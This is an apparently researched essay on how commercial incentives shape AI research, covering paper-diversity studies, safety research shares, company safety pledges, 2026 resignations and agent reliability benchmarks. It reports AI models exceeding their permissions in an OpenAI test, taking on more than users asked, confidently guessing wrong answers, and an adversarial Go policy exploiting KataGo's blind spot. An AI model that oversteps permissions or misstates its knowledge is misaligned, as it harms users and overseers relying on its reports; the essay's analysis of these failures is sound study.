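Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies specialised in language, vision, recommendation, advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips. Universities and other public institutions did relatively more work on health, law, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

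Companies also did relatively more research on adversarial examples, inputs that people alter on purpose to fool a network. This is robustness research, so it is one exception to the claim that commercial focus diverts research from robust systems. Companies had reason to do it because their products ran on networks that people could fool.

Papers from a fairly small number of companies may be less diverse than papers from universities around the world simply because fewer organisations produced them. So the team also compared 188 individual organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. They ran 18 versions of this regression, and companies came out less diverse in 15. But a result's t-value, its size divided by its standard error, should be at least about 2 before anyone rules out chance, and it is smaller than that in 13 of the 18. The published table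 has a star for p < 0.1 beside all of these 13, which must be a mistake, because one of them has a t-value of −0.15, for which p would be about 0.88.

Nine of the versions also cannot separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being a particular organisation, because they include a separate term for each organisation. Google, for example, was a company in all three years, so its own term already absorbs any effect of being a company. The stronger company effect that Klinger and colleagues report in these versions should therefore be disregarded. The company effect has a t-value beyond 2 in only two of the other nine versions.

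The ranking of individual organisations fits a simple contrast between business and academia even less well. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research for their size and type, as did Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error are wide. Those four universities are also among the companies' most frequent collaborators. Companies may have drawn them towards deep learning with data, computing power and jobs. Or leading researchers everywhere may have worked on deep learning because it was producing the best results, then collaborated with others doing the same.

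Papers with company authors received about 26 citations on average, compared with about 14 for other papers. They still received roughly twice as many after adjusting for year, number of institutions and topic. This suggests that companies influence what others study, but the gap could also exist because good papers attract more citations.

The timing weakens the most direct explanation, that companies narrowed the field by producing a growing share of its papers. The fifteen most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but in just under a fifth by early 2020, because everyone else's output grew faster. If companies held diversity down after 2017, they must have done it mainly by influencing other researchers. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and does not establish such an effect. They suggest following researchers who move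 into industry, or who start working with companies, to see whether their topics change.

The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they cover only the very start of the scaling race that Sutskever complained about. A count of published papers today would also miss much of it, because the leading laboratories keep their most valuable methods secret.

### Talent and computing power

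Companies' control over the resources for research is much better documented than their effect on its direction. The main figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* presents them together with some related data:

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
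| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. In Canada, academic demand for graphics chips on the national computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform has recently been able to meet only 20% of it.

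These figures support the charge that companies decide which expensive experiments are run. Brookings adds that universities cannot leave applications to industry and keep basic research, because in AI the two overlap. For example, Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and it went into products almost immediately.

But concentrated resources do not necessarily narrow the range of ideas. Academics who cannot afford to train a large model have a good reason to work on something else, so their lack of funding could even preserve variety, and public computing programmes might reduce that variety. An American plan from 2023 would have spent $2.6 billion over six years on computing and data for researchers. This would have helped academics examine commercial models and work independently of companies, but many would probably have used the chips for more deep learning.

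Jurowetzki and colleagues come closer to showing how companies might steer the field. They collected 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 and used the listed affiliations to reconstruct researchers' careers. They found a growing net flow of people from universities to industry, and researchers who worked on deep learning or had more impact were more likely to move. Researchers' citations rose at first after the move, then declined as they spent more time in industry.

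This supports the complaint about a brain drain, but the effect on the diversity of research is less obvious. If companies mostly hire deep-learning specialists, a larger share of the researchers left at universities will work on other things. Hiring narrows academic research only if students choose subjects that lead to these jobs, or if professors move to subjects that bring in more money. This seems very likely, and it would be a way for commerce to concentrate research. However, the study can't measure this effect because it has no salary data, and so can't separate the attraction of pay from that of computing power.

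Companies can also discourage research directly. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. In the paper, Gebru and her colleagues argued, among other things, that the focus on such models drew researchers away from work needing fewer resources. The case shows that a company may resist criticism of a profitable method. It is harder to know how often companies also block work on alternatives.

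### What researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not think neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence.

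The researchers who doubted scaling were probably not the ones doing it. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, few of whom could have afforded to train a leading model whatever they believed. So even if most researchers doubted the dominant approach while the field concentrated on it, that would not necessarily mean they were choosing what pays over what they believe in, as in Acemoglu's model.

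The percentages also describe fewer people than they seem to, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% answered those on the public perception of AI. On reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered, or about 160 people, thought that human-level performance would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. People who study formal reasoning were probably more likely to answer. It is also unclear how anyone would measure whether a system is 50% symbolic.

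Developments since then have gone against the majority's view, at least on what the systems can do. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report saw weaknesses in the models of the time that included long-term planning, memory for past events and continual learning. Planning has improved considerably, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show, and added software now supplies some of the missing memory, but continual learning has changed less.

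The respondents could still defend their answer, because the question was about scaling *current* approaches. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on tools such as proof checkers. If these count as new approaches, scaling alone did not produce the advances. But companies adopted them quickly, which would be surprising if they were locked into one method. However, each addition could be attached to a language model, and lock-in would be more of an obstacle to a method that had to replace language models.

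Professional bodies concluded that funders should support more variety. AAAI (2025) urged the US government to fund many approaches, pointing out that neural networks were once underappreciated. That July, the Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) proposed six directions that might succeed the current one. At a later discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), lead author David Jensen said that AI has always advanced through "ideas that didn't fit the dominant paradigm".

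AlexNet fits Jensen's description, but the progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 does not, because most of it came from developing the dominant method further. One of the six directions, systems of many cooperating AI agents, has since become a normal way to use language models. The case for variety is stronger as insurance. The OECD essay acknowledges that concentration might save effort that would otherwise go into dead ends. But it compares research to an investment portfolio, in which putting everything into one asset is usually unwise even if it looks best.

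### Money for the alternatives

Private investors do fund some of these alternatives. AMI Labs, LeCun's world-model company, raised about $1 billion in 2026. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product. Combined funding for the Allen Institute's and DARPA's 2018 programmes on common sense was less than a fifth of what AMI Labs raised. It is hard to argue that commercial enthusiasm for AI left the alternatives with less money than before.

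These sums are small compared with what language models receive. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, forty times what AMI Labs raised. The investors behind these smaller sums were also backing two of the most famous people in deep learning, and both of those companies work with neural networks. A young researcher with an unfashionable idea about logic could not expect the same backing. However, symbolic research may need much less money. AlexNot, the symbolic program for Chollet's puzzles, cost a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle to run, so comparing funding makes such work look more neglected than comparing the number of researchers would.

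Whether the alternatives get too little money depends on what an extra dollar would achieve there and in deep learning. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a company that raises its spending on training computation from $1 billion to $1.1 billion lowers its model's loss by about 0.5%. Later kinds of training may bring better returns. The same $100 million could pay 100 researchers for several years to test whether a neglected method works at all, which seems a much better use for the field. The company may still prefer to improve its model, because a slightly better model can win customers within months, while a successful test of a new method could help a competitor.

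## How much research effort goes to safety

A company choosing between slightly improving its model and testing a neglected method could instead spend the money on making deep learning safer. A field that pursues a single method could still work hard on safety, so anyone judging the diversion claim has to measure safety effort separately. Papers are the easiest thing to count, and by recent counts, safety makes up between 2% and about 8% of AI research.

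### Counting papers

The lowest estimate comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled over the period, but safety's share stayed small because so much other AI research appeared. ETO's first study, covered in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, found that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of those by Chinese authors.

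A rough estimate from newer ETO data, for 2019 to 2024, puts safety's share of AI articles at just under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The rise from 2% may not be real, because ETO also changed its underlying database between the two counts.

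ETO defines safety very broadly. Its *How we define AI safety* covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and testing, but leaves out most work on privacy and general improvements in accuracy. The definition centres on the gap between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, the same gap Marcus complained about in 2018. It would probably cover both a paper explaining why a network cannot copy odd numbers and one on stopping a very capable system from deceiving its developers, and the 2% figure does not separate the two. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

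Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Two of the conferences specialise in ethics and fairness. At the four general ones, responsible AI made up about 8% of papers, a share that has been flat since 2019. The category includes fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security and safety, which accounted for 641 of the 1,521 papers. If the mix is similar at the general conferences, security and safety make up a little over 3% of their papers.

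The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, is also the narrowest. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three major machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety only if it dealt with risks from advanced AI or with misalignment, while reliability, truthfulness and fairness fell into other classes. By this measure, safety's share of papers grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

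| Count | What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Nearly anything that helps AI work as intended | All AI articles in English | About 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | The same | The same | Just under 3% (implied) |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Safety, security, fairness, transparency, privacy | Papers at four general AI conferences | About 8%, flat since 2019 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2026 | Risks from advanced AI and misalignment | Papers at two machine-learning conferences so far that year | 8.3%, up from 0.3% in 2019 |

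The narrowest definition gives the highest share because the three conferences mostly publish research on machine learning itself, whereas ETO's total includes every article that applies AI to cancer scans or crop yields. The conference figures are therefore a better measure of how much the builders of AI methods care about safety.

Those figures match at 8% only by coincidence, and their trends differ. The newest count includes only nine safety papers from 2019, while Stanford HAI counted 329 papers on responsible AI at its six conferences that year. Researchers were already publishing heavily on adversarial examples by then, so the language model must have put most of that work in another category. The growth from nine papers to 999 therefore exaggerates the increase in concern about safety. Much of that growth reflects researchers moving to the risks of advanced AI, a topic that barely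 existed at these conferences in 2019.

That increase still fits poorly with the diversion claim. The share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made language models the industry's main interest. Most of the growth also came from outside the organisations set up to work on safety. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the study could check in 2026. A dominant method seems able to attract researchers from outside those organisations to its safety problems.

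How much this research helps depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 concern either interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) or alignment training. Alignment training also makes a model more useful to customers, so companies would want some of this research even if they had no interest in preventing disasters.

### Staff, money and publications at the companies

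The leading companies do not regularly publish what share of their staff or computing power goes to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team under Sutskever and Jan Leike 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

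The best-known attempt to compare companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company did better than a D+ and six got an F.

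These grades are a weaker measure of research effort than they appear. Only two of the 37 indicators concern research, one covering a company's own technical safety work and the other its support for outside researchers. Most of the rest cover policies, testing and disclosure. Companies also earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised, and for answering the institute's survey. Four of the nine companies did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute does address staffing at xAI, where it reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

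Figures for safety funding are scattered. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is less than 0.02% of the $40 billion funding round OpenAI had announced a year earlier, but it excludes the salaries and computing of the company's own safety researchers, which probably cost far more. In March the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that "AI resilience" was a core focus of this money. That term covers independent testing and industry standards as well as safety research, so the amount for research could be large or small.

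Company publications show more about which problems get attention. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, and asked which kinds of work the companies had a commercial reason to do. They named three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the incentives to improve much:

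- *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour;
- *multi-agent safety*, which deals with what happens when many AI systems interact;
- *safety by design*, which means building systems in ways that allow guarantees about their behaviour.

The last of these is the closest to what critics of deep learning want. The study therefore gives the diversion claim some support, with evidence about safety research itself. But 80 papers from three companies are a small sample, and companies may keep some safety work secret to avoid helping people get around it.

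Two of the three gaps were still visible at the main conferences in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists 45 papers on multi-agent safety and five on model organisms among its 2,328 papers. Its count leaves out reports and blog posts, which it says are the only place much safety research appears. This omission especially affects the count for model organisms, since companies have published several well-known examples on their own websites.

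Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared how five companies and six American universities study AI models after release. They found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, compared with 6% of university papers, so the profit motive cannot fully explain the low share. University researchers have little access to data on how people use commercial models, which makes these subjects hard to study from outside.

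Publication counts can be a misleading measure of effort, since one paper may take a week and another two years. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which sorts company publications by title, opens by warning that its measure has a dubious connection to the question it was meant to answer.

If companies leave gaps in safety research, universities are the obvious place to fill them. The ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report notes that academics have no duty to shareholders. It also raises the questions of whether they need far more computing power and whether industry partnerships would create too great a conflict of interest. Among those who answered the survey's questions on this theme, 57.86% named a lack of resources as a concern. However, the wording referred to AI *ethics* research, and the chapter's percentages suggest that only about 160 people answered, a third of all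 respondents. Researchers in almost any field would say they need more money, so the finding is better evidence of frustration than of a shortage, though it agrees with the figures on computing power.

### What companies gain from safety work

Businesses that buy AI want it to be reliable. Stanford HAI's report includes a McKinsey survey of business leaders outside China, in which 71% said their organisations were actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy, up from 55% a year earlier, and 61% said the same of cybersecurity risk. In the survey, 62% named security and risk as an obstacle to using AI agents at full scale. A developer that solved these problems could expect to sell more agents, so it has a strong commercial reason to fund some kinds of safety research, such as the work companies have done on adversarial examples.

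Buyers worry much less about some risks. Only 29% of the organisations were working to reduce the risk of autonomous or unintended actions. Only 5% were working on physical safety, but just 7% considered it relevant to them. An insurance company, for example, has little reason to worry that its chatbot will injure someone. Relying on customers is also weak for this reason, because they pay to prevent the harms that would fall on them.

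Rare catastrophes are the extreme case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that a company worth $100 billion could remove the danger with $300 million of extra research. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

so the research is well worth its cost to society. The company, however, can lose no more than it is worth. Its own expected loss is

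0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

and the research costs three times as much. Stricter liability would not fix this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. A rule that required the research, or compulsory insurance, might. Founders and employees may also care about more than the company's value, and several companies began with stated concerns about safety. The calculation shows only what the market would reward if nobody did.

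A company that delays development risks falling behind its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 version of the policy drops the promise to pause unilaterally and makes delay depend partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind first wrote in its framework that it "would" put development on hold, then that it might, and later removed the commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk level with one to develop with mitigations.

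Anthropic's defence is that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. This is a reasonable argument, but every competitor can make it, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. It would also apply equally if the companies were racing to build hybrid systems, because it is an argument about competition.

A company that drops a promise to pause does not necessarily do less safety research. If it is racing competitors, it might even spend more on such research, hoping to make its next model safe enough to release on schedule. But it would favour research that produces results before that release over long-term work on guarantees.

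### The resignations of autumn 2026

Company employees know things about research priorities that paper counts can't show, and some spoke publicly in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that he had warned of human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, also thought the long-term danger was serious but judged current models low-risk.

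David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded staff at all the leading laboratories to leave.

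These departures deserve some weight because people who give up well-paid jobs to issue a warning are probably sincere, and Robinson's job required knowing how the company tested its models. Robinson's account of the culture and OpenAI's account of its controls could both be true, since a company can add procedures that its managers then treat as a formality. Outsiders could check OpenAI's reply if the company named releases it had delayed and explained why.

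Resignations are a poor measure of research effort, however. A company with 200 safety staff and ordinary turnover of 10% a year would lose 20 annually, and satisfied people rarely announce that they are staying. The public complaints were about responsibility and culture, which a company could get badly wrong while employing hundreds of safety researchers. The reported complaints did not blame the choice of deep learning over other methods. Coxon and Hubinger, who worked at the same company, both took the danger seriously but drew opposite conclusions about whether to work there.

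Bengio's advice could change how much safety research gets done. Researchers who leave AI companies can publish freely and choose problems with no commercial value, including the gaps Delaney and colleagues found. But they lose access to unreleased models and to the computing power needed to study them, the shortage the AAAI report describes. Their old employers would also lose the staff most likely to object to a risky release. Leaving makes most sense for people whose research doesn't need a company's models, or whose objections the company already ignores.

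## Are today's general systems reliable?

The critics' central prediction was that deep learning would stay brittle however far companies scaled it. If they were right, safety researchers who work on these models will keep repairing failures that return in another form. It is hard to test the prediction as a single claim, because a system can be dependable in one respect and hopeless in another. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle refunds, for example, would need to know:

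- how often the agent gets a refund right (average accuracy);
- whether it does the same thing when the same case comes up again (consistency);
- how it copes with cases unlike those in its training (unfamiliar inputs);
- what happens when a customer tries to trick it (adversaries);
- whether it recognises a case that it should pass to a person (knowing its limits).

Average accuracy has risen greatly since Marcus collected GPT-2's mistakes, and language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But the bank still needs answers to its other questions.

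### Small errors in long tasks

The formula behind LeCun's argument against language models gives an agent that is right on 99% of steps about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task, and one that is right on 99.9% about a 90% chance. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail, but these assumptions are usually false.

Agents can recover from errors. If an agent has an error rate of e per step and repairs a fraction c of its errors, its chance of finishing n steps is

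P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e at 1% and c at 90%, the chance of finishing 100 steps is again about 90%, because catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the best-known measure of agents' progress, attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

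Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that is right on 99% of steps overall could make all its errors in one task out of a hundred, where it misreads the instructions and gets every step wrong.

| An agent that is right on 99% of steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 37% |
| Independent errors, nine in ten repaired | 90% |
| All errors in one task out of a hundred | 99% |

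Correlated errors therefore help with long tasks, but they make checking less useful. If three agents each err on 10% of cases independently, a majority vote is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they all err on the same cases, the vote is still wrong in 10%, and there is no disagreement to show which cases need a second look. A company that uses several copies of one model to check each other's work should expect an error rate closer to 10%.

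### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how performance falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and runs an AI agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P is the agent's chance of success, and k sets how quickly P falls as t increases. The task length h, at which the agent succeeds half the time, is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

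*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. These figures make k about 0.81, and on the same curve the 99% horizon is about half a minute.

That last number is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Cutting a half-hour task to three minutes may therefore do little to make an agent reliable.

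METR finds that the 80% and 50% horizons follow very similar trends, which is evidence against the strong version of the critics' prediction. If scaled-up models stayed brittle, the 80% horizon should have stalled while the 50% horizon grew. The original paper put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about seven months since 2019, and possibly less since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. At those rates, and with GPT-5's gap between the two horizons, agents can do at 80% reliability what they could do at 50% about 10 to 17 months earlier. Reliability on tasks of a fixed length is improving, but customers keep giving agents longer tasks.

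Newer measurements are much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it was estimating how long a person would take. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

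METR's figures also show that errors cluster strongly on particular tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The same task five times

The most direct test of consistency comes from Rabanser and colleagues, part of the Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was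 in its work.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even when the researchers had set the models, where possible, to always pick the most likely next word. Rounding in the servers' arithmetic can still make two runs diverge.

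Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent. In five attempts, it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time, but succeeds all five times only 33% of the time. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one valid proof, but an airline using the agent to handle the same refund request from five customers needs it to succeed every time.

However, consistency scores alone are a poor measure of brittleness. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, an agent gets a perfect score on a task if it always fails or always succeeds, and a score of 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that is partway through gaining a new ability can therefore have a lower average score even if it hasn't become worse at anything it could already do. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a weak model can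 fail consistently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary because they have more ways to solve a problem.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many had trouble when a user said "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Newer models were only modestly better at this. Marcus had complained about this kind of sensitivity to surface features, and it is odd that it persists now that most agents can handle real technical faults.

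More encouragingly, the agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But on GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling which of their answers were right. An agent's confidence can match its success rate without helping users decide which answers to check, as when it reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right.

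The study has clear limits. It used one software setup per benchmark and an AI model to judge violations, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the jump in ability of late 2026. Errors in the airline benchmark also made agents look more overconfident than they were. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, and when the group used only the other 26, the agents' confidence matched their results more closely.

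### Guessing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures knowing one's limits with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It asks factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The rate shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

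A low rate doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so the missing figures can be worked out. Those marked ≈ below are calculated in this way:

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% |
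| GPT-6.2 Astra | ≈65–79% | 59% | ≈12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | ≈5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ≈48% | 4% | ≈2% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Carbon. The two models are about equally useful if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is better when wrong answers do more harm than that, so a pharmacist should probably choose it, while a student preparing for a quiz might choose Fable.

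All five are large language models that companies built by broadly the same method, yet their guessing rates run from 4% to 59%. It is hard to blame deep learning itself for a fault that varies this much among deep-learning models. The rates are also evidence against the idea that scale will cure the fault. The two models that lead the company's overall index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both guess more than half the time, while LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark's page, at 8%.

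Training and incentives are a better explanation. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only raise a model's score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) complained that every major evaluation had encouraged models, and the laboratories training them, to attempt every question. Google has since shown that a developer can change this behavior quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in late 2025, had a rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the old version of the test in September 2026. The 4% in the table comes from the revised version, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two figures for Argon aren't comparable.

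The caution may have reduced accuracy. Argon answered 50% of the old questions correctly, five points less than the Gemini model before it and 13 less than GPT-6 Astra. But Carbon was then ten points more accurate than Argon and kept most of the caution, so a developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and caution.

Buyers who read only a developer's announcement could get a very different impression. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within about three hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%. The bank would need to know both the 2% and 50% rates, which can both be accurate if they come from different tests. A model that knows most of what people ask will seldom be wrong, even if it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

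### Unfamiliar problems and unclear goals

The critics' prediction has failed most clearly on unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra and several later models nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. But those games have a definite goal, and software can tell whether a player has reached it.

Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. One task in METR's November update had models design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and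 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A system can fall short of a good employee without being brittle, and three years earlier nobody would have thought of making the comparison. These results suggest that the remaining weakness has less to do with novelty than with working out what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand the request, and takes on more than the user asked for.

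OpenAI had reported strong progress on a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a big improvement on a failure that OpenAI knew about and could test for, but it offers less assurance about other failures or other versions. Mowshowitz's complaint concerns the version released about two months later. Even for the failure tested, zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

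### Superhuman players with a blind spot

A system's average failure rate matters least when someone is trying to make it fail. Suppose a model fails on one in a million possible inputs. A user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who has found one of the bad inputs can send it every time.

The clearest demonstration comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any person. Their program was not good at Go, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudges. The method was simple enough for people to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help.

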